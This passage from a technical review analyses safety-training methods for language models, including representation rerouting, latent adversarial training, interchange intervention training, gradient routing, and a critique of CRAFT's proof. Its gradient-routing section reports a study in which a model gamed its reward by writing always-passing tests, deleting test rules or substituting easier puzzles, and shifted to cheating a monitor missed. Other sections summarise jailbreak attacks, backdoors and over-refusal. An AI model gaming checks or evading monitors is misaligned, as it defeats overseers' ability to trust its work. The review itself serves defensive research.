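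Later evaluations have been less favourable. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), Schwinn and Geisler made three changes to an attack from the original evaluation and succeeded on every attempt against both released models. Ordinary users can't carry out this attack, because it optimises the vectors fed into the model instead of choosing words. Its success still shows that both models could produce the harmful text. The 2024 robustness scores were all attack success rates. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) benchmarked 13 attacks and five defences and found that evaluations on several dimensions often contradict conclusions drawn from that rate alone.

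The most informative result comes from *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025), which studied the rerouted Llama-3-8B. On single exchanges, a probe distinguished the model's activations for harmful answers from those for harmless ones with 99.9% accuracy. Yet 54.2% of automated attacks that approached a harmful topic gradually over several turns succeeded, according to a scoring model whose ratings did not always match the researchers' own. By the end of each of the five successful conversations the researchers examined closely, the activations for the harmful answer were closer to those for harmless text. When the same answer followed a direct request instead, its activations shifted back towards the harmful cluster.

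This undercuts the argument for rerouting, which rests on the assumption that the activations behind a harmful answer are the same whichever attack elicits it. Here the activations differed even though the words were identical. The finding is consistent with rerouting working only where it has moved the activations, but Bullwinkel and colleagues observed the activations' positions without intervening on them in the rerouted model. The original Llama model showed the same drift over a conversation. Zou and colleagues had limited their claims to single-turn conversations.

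CRAFT's reward for hidden states and penalties based on a probe's score also constrain where hidden states lie. They favour a different region than rerouting does, but a model can likewise satisfy them by changing a variable that later layers ignore.

### Response to disturbance: latent adversarial training

Ordinary adversarial training searches for prompts that make a model misbehave and trains the model to behave well on them. Latent adversarial training searches instead for changes to the model's activations that cause misbehaviour, and trains the model to behave well despite them. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) argues that fine-tuning often suppresses a capability without removing it, and that activations represent concepts more abstractly than text does, so training against perturbed activations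 may reach the circuitry behind the behaviour.

Let $f_\theta$ be the layers before the disturbance and $g_\theta$ the layers after it. In the older, untargeted version, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \; \max_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert_2 \le \varepsilon} \; \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big),$$

where $x_i$ is a prompt, $y_i$ the desired answer and $\delta_i$ a vector of length at most $\varepsilon$ added to the activations. The inner search looks for the disturbance that makes the desired answer least likely, and the outer one adjusts the weights so that the model gives that answer anyway. Sheshadri and colleagues use a targeted version, in which the inner search looks for the disturbance that makes a particular harmful answer, $\tilde y_i$, most likely:

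$$\delta_i^{*} = \arg\min_{\lVert \delta \rVert_2 \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta),\, \tilde y_i\big).$$

In one training step, the model reads a harmful request, and an optimiser adjusts vectors at four layers, only at the request's tokens, to make the harmful answer as likely as the limits on the vectors' length allow. With those vectors in place, training changes the weights to make a refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely. Further training on harmless conversations, or a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on them, keeps the model useful.

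In the toy model, a harmful prompt has its activation at $(1, 1)$, and the optimiser can move it by a distance of up to $\varepsilon = 2$. If the model refuses when $a > 0$, the optimiser can move the activation to $(-1, 1)$, and the model complies. Widening $b$ to 3 doesn't help, because refusal depends only on $a$. If training instead changes the later layers so that the model refuses when $a + b > -1$, the nearest point at which it complies is $3/\sqrt{2} \approx 2.12$ away, which is beyond the optimiser's limit. The model still answers harmless prompts at $(-1, -1)$. This change lowers the loss without moving the activations on ordinary prompts.

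Training could also keep the rule $a > 0$ and raise $a$ from 1 to 3 on harmful prompts. Both solutions resist every disturbance of length 2, so the loss does not distinguish a model with a backup route from a model with one strongly expressed variable. It rules out refusals that small internal changes can reverse, but does not constrain which variable produces the refusals.

For Llama-3-8B, the attack success rates were:

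| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model rewords the request | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| The attacker writes the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| An optimised string follows the request | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |

The model in the last column was trained against disturbances of its input vectors as well as its later activations, so these figures don't isolate the effect of training against disturbances of the later activations. It scored 61.3% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 63.8% for the original model. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their automated grader may have counted many failed attacks as successes. They also manually found attack prompts that still worked.

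Even a loss of zero would cover only the training prompts, the four chosen layers and disturbances within the limit. The optimiser may miss the worst disturbance, and a new jailbreak may move the activations further than $\varepsilon$. The method has the advantage of not requiring anyone to know which prompt would cause the unwanted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues use it against backdoors, which are behaviours set off by a secret trigger in the prompt. The search may find the internal state that the trigger produces even if no one could guess the trigger.

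### Causal role: interchange intervention training

With interchange intervention training, developers choose a causal model in advance and train the network to behave as that model predicts when activations change hands. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, turn the swap described earlier as a test into a loss:

$$\sum_{\text{base},\,\text{source}} \mathrm{Loss}\Big(\mathrm{IntInv}(\mathcal{C}, \text{base}, \text{source}, V),\; \mathrm{IntInv}(\mathcal{N}^\theta, \text{base}, \text{source}, \Pi(V))\Big).$$

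$\mathcal{C}$ is the causal model, $V$ is one of its variables, $\mathcal{N}^\theta$ is the network, and $\Pi(V)$ is the set of neurons developers assigned to $V$. $\mathrm{IntInv}$ is the output on the base input after the swap.

Their smallest example is a network that computes AND. It receives two inputs, $p$ and $q$, each 1 for true and 0 for false, and calculates

$$n_1 = 0.45p + 0.05q, \qquad n_2 = 0.05p + 0.5q, \qquad o = n_1 + n_2 - 1.$$

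The network answers "true" when $o$ is positive. Only $(1, 1)$ gives a positive value, 0.05, so the network is right on all four inputs. In the causal model, $V_1$ stores $p$, $V_2$ stores $q$, and the output is true when $p$ and $q$ are both true. The developers assign $n_1$ to $V_1$ and $n_2$ to $V_2$.

With $(0, 1)$ as the base and $(1, 0)$ as the source, swapping the first variable makes $V_1$ true in the causal model. $V_2$ is already true, so the answer should be "true". In the network, the same swap changes $n_1$ from 0.05 to 0.45 and leaves $n_2$ at 0.5. The output is $0.45 + 0.5 - 1 = -0.05$, which means "false".

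Training corrects this by raising $o$. The published weights match one step of gradient descent on a logistic loss with a step size of 0.1. The slope of that loss at $o = -0.05$ is $\sigma(-0.05) - 1 \approx -0.512$, so each parameter rises by 0.0512 times its effect on $o$. The offset rises from $-1$ to $-0.9488$. The weight from $p$ to $n_1$ rises from 0.45 to 0.5012 because $p$ was 1 in the source, and the weight from $q$ to $n_2$ rises from 0.5 to 0.5512 because $q$ was 1 in the base. The two weights that multiplied zeros don't change. In the final sum, the weights on $n_1$ and $n_2$ rise from 1 to 1.0231 and 1.0256.

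The same swap now gives

$$o = 1.0231 \times 0.5012 + 1.0256 \times 0.5512 - 0.9488 \approx 0.13,$$

so the network answers "true". Its four ordinary answers haven't changed. Before the step, it agreed with the causal model on 26 of the 32 possible swaps. After it, the two agree on all 32. Training on ordinary inputs alone could have stopped before this step, since every answer was already right.

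If the loss is zero for every pair of inputs and every variable, the causal model is an abstraction of the network under the chosen alignment. A variable with no effect on the output, such as $b$ under the toy rule $a > 0$, can't meet that condition. A backup route, as under the rule $a + b > -1$, also raises the loss.

Geiger and colleagues also tested whether making the variables easy to decode is enough. They trained ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, on grids of four handwritten digits in which the first digit indicates which of the other three is the answer. Some digit combinations appeared only in the test. They trained one version together with linear probes that had to read each digit from the activations assigned to that digit.

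| Training | Correct answers on new combinations | Swaps that match the causal model on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 20.6% |
| With probes | 0% | 20.5% |
| With extra examples made by exchanging digits | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| With interchange interventions | 93.9% | 94.9% |

Training for decodability changed almost nothing in this small image network. This is close to an experimental example of the worry about latent geometry, though not in a chat model. On a navigation task, however, training with probes raised agreement on swaps from 44.3% to 68.4% for new colour combinations, close to the 70.6% reached with interchange interventions.

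The results with extra examples show that the right data can produce causal structure without a loss term on activations. But in a third task, with the 12-layer language model BERT, training on extra examples gave perfect answers and very low agreement on swaps. With interchange intervention training, answer accuracy and swap agreement were both close to 100% when the developers chose layer 6 or later.

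For refusal, the causal model is hard to write. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) points out that the researcher supplies this model and training then imposes it on the network. Unlike AND, "harmful" has no exact definition, so developers would need to label every training prompt. If all the prompts labelled harmful contained violent vocabulary, a network could satisfy the loss with a variable that tracks the vocabulary. Swapping that variable's value would change the refusal exactly as the causal model predicts, yet the network would still answer a harmful request without that vocabulary.

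The digit experiment also depended on the assumption that all four digits use the same code, so activations for one could replace those for another. Without swaps between positions, accuracy on new combinations fell to 0.09%. A later application, *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), also starts from a causal graph and an assignment of its variables to parts of the network.

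### Location: gradient routing

Gradient routing gives up on specifying what the mechanism should be and specifies where the network should learn it. Training normally updates every weight on every example. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, block some of these updates according to the data. In the simplest form, developers divide the weights into a part to keep, $\theta_K$, and a part to remove later, $\theta_R$. An example $x_i$ then produces the updates

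$$\theta_K \leftarrow \theta_K - \eta\, m_i \nabla_{\theta_K} \mathcal{L}(x_i), \qquad \theta_R \leftarrow \theta_R - \eta\, \nabla_{\theta_R} \mathcal{L}(x_i),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $m_i$ is 0 for examples of the unwanted kind and 1 for the rest. The whole network still produces the output. After training, developers delete $\theta_R$ and see whether the unwanted behaviour goes with it.

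Routing is meant for incomplete labels, since with perfect labels one could discard the unwanted examples. In a model with 28 million parameters trained on children's stories, Cloud and colleagues tried to remove the ability to predict stories about forests and trees. When they labelled only some of these stories, routing removed more of the ability than filtering out the labelled ones did, though it also worsened performance on other stories. They attribute the stronger removal to absorption. Once the removable part of the network contains features useful for such stories, it also handles the unlabelled ones, so training pushes the rest of the network less strongly to learn them.

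The effects of deletion can be hard to interpret. In a larger test, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology to a small set of neurons in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology texts and by 1.94 on general educational text, so deletion alone did not show a selective effect on virology. After brief retraining, first on general text and then on two virology examples, the loss remained 0.18 above its original level on virology texts, compared with 0.03 on general text.

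Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured how much training it takes to restore deleted knowledge. They routed biology articles in a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. After the deletion, the model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to match a normally trained model. A model that had never seen biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental articles needed the same amount. With RMU, an unlearning method that pushes activations on unwanted text towards a random direction, 13 million tokens were enough.

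This comparison is directly relevant to objectives that constrain the position of activations, because Zou and colleagues developed representation rerouting from RMU. RMU seems to have moved the activations but left much of the knowledge in the weights. Some of the gap between routing and RMU may come from timing, since routing acts throughout training and RMU acts on a finished model.

The newest application concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles for which it wrote both a solution and the test that checked it. The model could cheat by writing a test that always passes, deleting a rule from the test, or substituting an easier puzzle. A monitor detected only the first kind of cheating.

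When Ward and colleagues used the monitor to reduce the reward, the model stopped writing empty tests but instead deleted the rule in about 26% of its attempts. In the routed version, they added two sets of neurons. Attempts that the monitor flagged updated only the first set, and all others updated both. With both sets in place, this model wrote empty tests in up to 38% of attempts. Removing the first set brought cheating of every kind close to zero, and the model then solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training.

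A control experiment by Ward and colleagues makes the result more convincing. They added the same neurons and deleted the same set, but let every attempt update both the neurons they later deleted and those they kept. After the deletion, this model still cheated in about 22% of attempts, so deleting neurons was not enough by itself. However, the routed model never took up the kinds of cheating that the monitor missed, presumably because empty tests already earned the reward. The experiment therefore can't show that the deleted neurons would have absorbed those kinds of cheating. In some smaller tests, on a model with 135 million parameters, undetected cheating occurred throughout training and the deletion still reduced it, but Ward and colleagues call their evidence for absorption weak.

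They also fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on coding transcripts, half of which contained cheating. When a prompt told the model to cheat, the routed version did so on none of 99 tasks, compared with about 30% for the model before fine-tuning and 80% for the version fine-tuned without routing. Each figure comes from a single training run. Without that prompt, most methods had low cheating rates, and it was unclear whether routing had an advantage.

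Routing alone doesn't guarantee that the behaviour ends up in the removable part. Unlabelled examples update both the removable part and the rest of the network, so the rest can learn its own way to produce the behaviour, and the removable part can pick up useful skills. Deleting the removable part reveals the first problem if the behaviour persists and the second if performance falls. The relearning test matters because deletion can still mislead when the removable part contains only a switch for a capability stored elsewhere.

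### Interventions in the loss

| Method | What training constrains | Intervention during training | What developers must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | Where activations lie on harmful and retained text | None | Examples of both kinds of text |
| Latent adversarial training | The output after a limited disturbance | The worst disturbance an optimiser finds | Good and bad answers to the same prompts, and a limit |
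| Interchange intervention training | The output after a swap | Activations copied between inputs | A causal model and an alignment |
| Gradient routing | Which weights learn from which data | None in the basic method | Some labels and a part of the network |

Latent adversarial training and interchange intervention training are the only two of these methods whose losses depend on the output after a change to the activations. A variable that later layers don't use can't lower either loss. Later forms of gradient routing come closer to this because they train the model to work without the part that will be removed. Shilov and colleagues switch off that part while training on examples known to be harmless, and Ward and colleagues do the same in a separate set of tasks.

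Of the two methods with interventions in the loss, only interchange intervention training requires a causal model beforehand, and the two can conflict. Take the harmful prompt at $(1, 1)$ again, with "harmful" assigned to $a$. Copying $a$ from a harmless prompt produces $(-1, 1)$, where interchange intervention training requires the model to comply but latent adversarial training with $\varepsilon = 2$ requires it to refuse. A model can satisfy both by raising $a$ to 3 on harmful prompts, because the swapped activation is then more than $\varepsilon$ away from the original. If the model develops a backup route to refusal instead, it resists the disturbance, but $a$ alone no longer decides whether it refuses. Developers who train for robustness may therefore get a model that is safer but harder to explain with a single variable.

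## A worked case: separating safe and unsafe reasoning in CRAFT

CRAFT rewards reasoning models partly for where their hidden states lie. Luo and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-4B-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They report large safety gains and offer a proof that the method rules out policies that are safe only on the surface. The gains look real, but the proof has a gap, and neither shows that the resulting arrangement of hidden states produces the refusals.

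### Superficial safety alignment

A reasoning model can refuse a request even when its chain of thought contains harmful material. *Towards Safe Reasoning in Large Reasoning Models via Corrective Intervention* describes this problem and warns that malicious users could exploit the harmful reasoning if they can read it. Luo and colleagues call the problem superficial safety alignment. In their example, a jailbreak asks for an anonymous letter calling a colleague's biracial marriage disgusting. The original model refuses but repeats the insult in its reasoning. The model trained with CRAFT also refuses, but its reasoning avoids the insult and describes such marriages as a natural part of diverse societies.

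The original model repeats the insult only to condemn it as harmful and discriminatory. Its reasoning counts as unsafe because of the words it contains, although the model reaches the right judgement and refuses. Training the model not to repeat the insult is reasonable if users can read the reasoning, but the repetition is not evidence of a hidden inclination to comply.

### Who assigns the labels

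The training labels come from a dataset built for an earlier defence, *Reasoning-to-Defend* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2025). Zhu and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model write reasoning for harmful and harmless requests and label each of its steps SAFE, UNSAFE or RETHINK, meaning the step needs another look. The model labelled most steps RETHINK, so they ran Llama Guard, a classifier that judges whether text is safe, over the steps to get more precise tags.

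One reasoning trace can carry all three tags. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a model responding to a request about hurting people tags its steps RETHINK, UNSAFE, UNSAFE, SAFE and SAFE, then refuses. CRAFT uses one label per trace and one activation, $h$, at the last token of the reasoning. Here the label depends on how one combines the tags, and the last token follows a step tagged SAFE even though earlier steps were tagged UNSAFE.

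Luo and colleagues first used such traces to show that Qwen3-4B-Thinking's activations separate into safe and unsafe regions. If they fed the dataset's text to Qwen, the plot shows how Qwen represents another model's reasoning, which may differ from how it arrives at its own refusals.

### The contrastive stage

Training has two stages. The first one learns a map of safe and unsafe reasoning. A small network called the projection head, $f_\omega$, turns $h$ into a vector $z$ of length one. CRAFT also keeps three prototypes, $\mu_{\text{safe}}$, $\mu_{\text{rethink}}$ and $\mu_{\text{unsafe}}$, which act as the centres of the three classes. The loss is a weighted sum of three terms, and the first of them is

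$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{proto}} = \max\big(0,\; \eta - z^{\top}\mu_{\text{safe}} + z^{\top}\mu_{\text{unsafe}}\big) + \gamma_{\text{rt}}\big(1 - z^{\top}\mu_{\text{rethink}}\big).$$

The part inside the maximum reaches zero once $z$ is more similar to the safe prototype than to the unsafe one by a margin $\eta$. As printed, the formula contains no label, so it would pull every trace, including unsafe ones, towards the safe prototype. Luo and colleagues, however, describe each kind of trace gathering around its own prototype. That result would require swapping the two prototypes when the trace is unsafe and applying the last part only to RETHINK traces.

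The instance loss makes $z$ insensitive to wording. It takes two altered versions of one trace, $z_i$ and $z_j$, which come from dropping tokens or paraphrasing, and draws them together while pushing them away from the other traces in a batch of $N$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{inst}} = -\log \frac{\exp(z_i^{\top} z_j / \tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{2N} \exp(z_i^{\top} z_k / \tau)}.$$

The constant $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes near neighbours from distant ones.

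The calibration loss trains a scorer, $g_\psi$, that turns $z$ into a safety score between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cal}} = \mathrm{BCE}\big(g_\psi(z),\, y_{\text{soft}}\big) + \beta_{\text{dist}}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{text}} \,\Vert\, g_\psi(z)\big).$$

The target $y_{\text{soft}}$ is 0 for UNSAFE, 0.5 for RETHINK and 1 for SAFE, and binary cross-entropy (BCE) penalises scores that differ from it. The other term penalises any difference between the score and $p_{\text{text}}$, the output of a frozen safety verifier that reads text. The scorer takes an activation as input but is trained partly to reproduce the verifier's output, so its score is a poor independent measure of the model's internal judgement.

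All three terms depend on the language model only through $z$. Training the projection head and the scorer can lower them even if the language model's weights never change. Clear separation in a plot of $z$ may therefore reflect what the head has learned to extract, much as a probe's accuracy does.

### The three rewards

In the second stage, the model generates reasoning and an answer $y$, and CRAFT computes three rewards:

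$$R_{\text{ls}} = \alpha \cos(z, \mu_{\text{safe}}) - \beta \cos(z, \mu_{\text{unsafe}}) + \gamma \cos(z, \mu_{\text{rethink}}),$$

$$R_{\text{txt}} = 2P(S \mid y) - 1, \qquad R_{\text{cons}} = 1 - \lvert p_z - P(S \mid y) \rvert.$$

$P(S \mid y)$ is the probability that the answer is safe according to StrongREJECT, an automated method for scoring responses to harmful requests, and $p_z$ is the safety score computed from $z$. The total reward is a weighted sum of the three, with positive weights.

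Because $z$ has length one, the latent semantic reward, $R_{\text{ls}}$, equals the projection of $z$ onto a single vector, the weighted sum of the three prototypes, each first scaled to length one. Two states with the same projection earn the same reward, however else they differ. The reward also increases with similarity to the RETHINK prototype, so the $z$ that maximises it is generally not the safe prototype itself.

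The consistency reward, $R_{\text{cons}}$, does not depend on whether the two scores are high or low. A harmful answer with $P(S \mid y) = 0$ and $p_z = 0$ receives the full consistency reward of 1. The textual reward, $R_{\text{txt}}$, discourages that answer by giving it $-1$.

CRAFT optimises the total reward with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several outputs for each prompt, compares each output's reward with the group's average, and changes the weights to make the above-average outputs more likely. In its standard form, GRPO treats the reward as a fixed number for each output and doesn't calculate how changing the weights would change $h$ for the same text. The second stage therefore mainly trains the model to write reasoning that produces a high-scoring $h$. Representation rerouting, by contrast, sends gradients through the activations directly.

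Only the last token's activation counts, so a model could exploit this by ending its reasoning with a reassuring sentence. The test results suggest that training did more than teach the model to add such a sentence, because classifiers applied to the reasoning also scored it as much less harmful.

### Results on the two models

Luo and colleagues trained on 2,500 harmful prompts from the dataset described above, plus harmless ones to limit over-refusal. They tested on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench and on requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark in three forms: plain, persuasively reworded, and refined by an automated attacker. GPT-4o judged whether the reasoning was harmful, with instructions to answer "not harmful" when unsure. They used the StrongREJECT scoring method to measure how harmful the final answers were.

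CRAFT reduced the original models' harm scores by an average of 82.1% for reasoning and 89.6% for final answers. (An earlier version of the paper gave 79.0% and 87.7%.) In their conference slides, Luo and colleagues put the gains over the best competing methods at 18.1% and 38.3%. Against two further attacks, GPTFuzzer and AutoDAN, which both generate jailbreak prompts automatically, CRAFT improved the safety of reasoning by 72.1% and of final answers by 85.9%.

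The main measure of the final answers was also the textual reward during training, so Luo and colleagues repeated the JailbreakBench test with Llama Guard as the judge. The table compares CRAFT with IPO, which replaces unsafe steps in the written reasoning and trains the model to prefer the corrected version. Lower scores are safer.

| Model | Training | Reasoning | Final answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
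| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Original | 0.669 | 0.358 | 0.514 |
| | IPO | 0.185 | 0.088 | 0.137 |
| | CRAFT | 0.158 | 0.051 | 0.105 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Original | 0.672 | 0.438 | 0.555 |
| | IPO | 0.061 | 0.006 | 0.034 |
| | CRAFT | 0.048 | 0.004 | 0.026 |

CRAFT had the lowest average of the eight models compared in each case, although two other methods scored 0.003 on the Llama model's final answers. This is good evidence that the model did not merely learn to get good scores from StrongREJECT. However, Llama Guard is not fully independent of the training, because it supplied many of the labels used for the prototypes and the latent scorer, and both latent rewards depend on those.

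The comparison with IPO is more informative about mechanism because IPO has no term for hidden states. It still achieved most of the same reduction on both models, so supervising the reasoning seems to account for most of the effect and supervising the hidden states for a smaller part.

The scores also put a lower limit on how much superficial safety remains in the ordinary, textual sense, where harmful reasoning is followed by an answer that Llama Guard judges safe. If each score is a share of prompts, Qwen with CRAFT produced harmful reasoning on 15.8% of them and a harmful answer on 5.1%, so at least 10.7% must have had harmful reasoning and a safe answer. The same subtraction gives at least 31.1% for the original Qwen model. For the Llama model, the minimum is 4.4% with CRAFT and 23.4% without, so the problem became much rarer in both models but did not disappear.

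Luo and colleagues report that scores on mathematics and coding tests improved by 8.0% on average, which they attribute to training on high-quality reasoning. In the earlier version they reported 4.7%, with the average over four tests rising from 43.7% to 46.8% for the Llama model and from 56.9% to 58.5% for Qwen. However, Qwen's score on one of the four, MATH-500, fell from 95.2% to 92.4%.

These tests don't measure how often a model refuses harmless requests. This matters because Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) found in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* that several training-based defences shifted reasoning models towards over-refusal.

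### What removing a reward can show

Luo and colleagues also retrained Qwen3-4B-Thinking without individual parts of CRAFT. The scores below come from the earlier version of the paper and average the harmfulness of reasoning and answers over the two benchmarks.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full CRAFT | 0.082 |
| Without the latent semantic reward | 0.353 |
| Without the consistency reward | 0.371 |
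| Without the contrastive stage | 0.423 |

Computing either latent reward requires the contrastive stage, so the last row describes training on the textual reward alone. The original model scored 0.524. Adding the consistency reward to the textual one lowers the score from 0.423 to 0.353, and adding the latent semantic reward instead lowers it to 0.371. Adding both lowers it to 0.082, a much larger drop than the two separate drops combined. Luo and colleagues' results show this interaction in one small model but do not explain it.

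If the runs otherwise match, an ablation of this kind shows that a reward had a causal effect during training, but it does not show that $z$, or anything $z$ measures, mediates refusal in the finished model.

The latent rewards could help for reasons unrelated to geometry. The textual reward scores only the final answer, so the run without the contrastive stage received no direct feedback on its reasoning. The missing control is a run in which the text verifier scores the written reasoning and no reward uses activations. If that run matched CRAFT, the benefit would come from judging the reasoning, and the hidden state would be just an indirect way to do that.

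Such a control might do worse than CRAFT simply because its rewards vary less. According to *Towards Safe Reasoning in Large Reasoning Models via Corrective Intervention*, just rewarding safe reasoning works poorly, partly because the sampled outputs vary too little. GRPO gets no training signal from a group of outputs whose rewards are all equal. A latent score is continuous, so it can still rank outputs that a text classifier scores the same. This finer-grained reward could improve training even if the model never uses the latent variable behind the score.

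### The proof, premise by premise

In their slides, Luo and colleagues claim that the consistency reward makes superficial safety alignment "provably sub-optimal". The formal version defines the problem through two scores, the latent score $p_z$ and the text score of the answer, $p_y = P(S \mid y)$. A policy, meaning the model as a generator of text, is superficially aligned if

$$p_y \approx 1 \quad\text{and}\quad \lvert p_z - p_y \rvert \geq \delta$$

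for some positive constant $\delta$. Proposition 5.1 then claims that any policy at a local optimum of the total reward satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lvert p_z - p_y \rvert\big] \leq C\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the size of a small change to the latent state and $C$ depends on how steeply the projection head and the scorer can respond to it.

Even a valid proof would bound only the disagreement between two classifiers. The definition represents unsafe reasoning only as a low $p_z$ and does not include the written chain of thought. A scorer that assigned 0.99 to every activation would meet the bound on every safe answer, including answers that followed harmful reasoning.

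One assumption, that the text evaluator stays fixed during training, is unproblematic. Another is that GRPO converges to a local optimum. Luo and colleagues trained on a limited budget and say that longer training yields further improvements, so the models they tested had probably not converged.

The local controllability assumption is harder to reconcile with the aim of the method. It states that for any policy, there is a slightly different policy with the same distribution of outputs but a slightly different latent state. The proof uses this to reduce a mismatch between $p_z$ and $p_y$ by moving $p_z$ towards $p_y$ without changing the probability of any output. If outputs include the reasoning, the model still writes the same harmful sentences before the same safe answer and gets a higher reward for them. If only the final answer counts as output, the latent state can still change without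 affecting whether the model refuses.

CRAFT should prevent this decoupling. The assumption compares two policies with different weights, and later layers of the second could compensate for the shifted state, so it doesn't prove that the original policy ignores that state. But if the assumption holds, the latent score can improve while behaviour stays the same, so an improved score isn't evidence of changed behaviour.

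The assumption also fits poorly with GRPO. The standard algorithm adjusts only the probabilities of outputs, so it has no gradient along any change in the weights that leaves those probabilities unchanged. The proof compares a policy with a better one that GRPO has no systematic way of finding.

### Where the proof fails

The final assumption is that the projection head and the scorer are Lipschitz continuous, so their outputs never change by more than a fixed multiple of the change in their inputs. This limits how much $p_z$ can change, but the proof requires that some small movement of the latent state bring $p_z$ closer to $p_y$. A scorer that is flat around the current state satisfies the Lipschitz condition, yet no small movement changes its output.

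If the scorer is not flat, moving $p_z$ towards $p_y$ raises the consistency reward but may lower the latent semantic reward. Luo and colleagues argue that the total must still rise because the change in the latent semantic reward is small when $\epsilon$ is small. This doesn't follow, because the gain in consistency is equally small.

A worked example shows that the two can cancel. Let $z$ lie on a circle, at an angle $\theta$ from the safe prototype, with the RETHINK prototype at 90° and the unsafe one at 180°. Let the latent score be $p_z = (1 + \cos\theta)/2$, which equals 1, 0.5 and 0 at the three prototypes, exactly as the calibration loss asks. Set all weights and coefficients to 1, and suppose that the answer is perfectly safe, so that $p_y = 1$. Then

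$$R_{\text{ls}} = 2\cos\theta + \sin\theta, \qquad R_{\text{txt}} = 1, \qquad R_{\text{cons}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \cos\theta),$$

$$R_{\text{total}} = 2.5\cos\theta + \sin\theta + 1.5.$$

The total is highest at $\theta \approx 21.8°$, where it is 4.19 and $p_z$ is 0.964. At $\theta = 0$, where the scores agree perfectly, the total is only 4.00. Making the answer slightly less safe to match $p_z$ also lowers the total, because the textual reward falls twice as fast as the consistency reward rises. The optimum therefore has a gap of 0.036 between the scores, and this gap stays the same however small $\epsilon$ is. Doubling $\gamma$, the coefficient on RETHINK, widens the gap to 0.11.

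So the proposition is false as stated, even if all its assumptions hold. The gap in this example is small, and the proof can be repaired for some cases. When $\gamma = 0$, both latent rewards peak at the safe prototype and the gap vanishes. A correct version would still be a theorem about scores, and it would need to assume that whenever $p_z$ is too low, some small movement raises it without lowering the latent semantic reward.

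### The position of RETHINK

Luo and colleagues describe the three kinds of trace as an ordered progression, with RETHINK as a transitional state near the boundary between the other two. The distances they report between the groups' centres in Qwen3-4B-Thinking make it possible to check this:

| Pair of centres | Distance |
|---|---|
| SAFE and UNSAFE | 41.81 |
| SAFE and RETHINK | 63.74 |
| RETHINK and UNSAFE | 54.06 |

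These can't be distances between values of $z$, because two vectors of length one are never more than 2 apart. RETHINK is farther from both of the others than they are from each other. If it lay halfway between them, it would be about 21 units from each.

The three distances form a triangle, so one can calculate where RETHINK falls along the line from SAFE to UNSAFE:

$$t = \frac{63.74^2 + 41.81^2 - 54.06^2}{2 \times 41.81^2} \approx 0.83.$$

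Measured along that line alone, RETHINK does lie between the two, 83% of the way to UNSAFE. Its distance from the line is

$$\sqrt{63.74^2 - (0.83 \times 41.81)^2} \approx 54,$$

which exceeds the whole distance from SAFE to UNSAFE. Most of what distinguishes RETHINK traces has nothing to do with the difference between safe and unsafe ones.

The training objective allows this arrangement because the prototype loss has no term that places $\mu_{\text{rethink}}$ between the other prototypes, and the calibration loss only trains the scorer to give RETHINK traces 0.5. The scorer can do this even if those traces are displaced a long way in some other direction that doesn't affect the score.

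RETHINK texts may differ from the other groups in phrasing, such as expressions of hesitation, more than in degree of harm, because their tags came mostly from a model's assessment of its own reasoning, which Llama Guard then refined. If so, the latent semantic reward partly encourages hesitant wording. This could well make a model safer, but it would not be movement along a scale from unsafe to safe.

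The plots raise a simpler problem for the idea that separation explains safety. The two reasoning models already showed clear separation before CRAFT was applied, yet they gave harmful answers to more than a third of the JailbreakBench requests, as judged by Llama Guard. Luo and colleagues present this separation as the observation that motivated CRAFT, and they found similar patterns in Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

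### Whether the last token holds the decision

CRAFT reads the activation at the end of the reasoning, but whether the model will refuse or comply may be determined much earlier. Ri and colleagues studied four other reasoning models, with about 7 to 20 billion parameters, and trained a linear probe on the activation at the first token of the reasoning. The probe predicted whether the model would refuse with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. (AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen refusal above a randomly chosen compliance, so 0.5 is chance.) A classifier given only the text of that token did little better than chance.

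They also cut the reasoning off after 20% of its length and sampled eight answers from each fragment. The eight answers mostly agreed, so later reasoning rarely changed the outcome. The separation between refusing and complying cases was high at the first token, fell in the middle and rose again at the end. A researcher who looked only at the end would see two distinct groups even if the early tokens had determined the result. These models had not undergone CRAFT, and CRAFT might make the later reasoning matter more.

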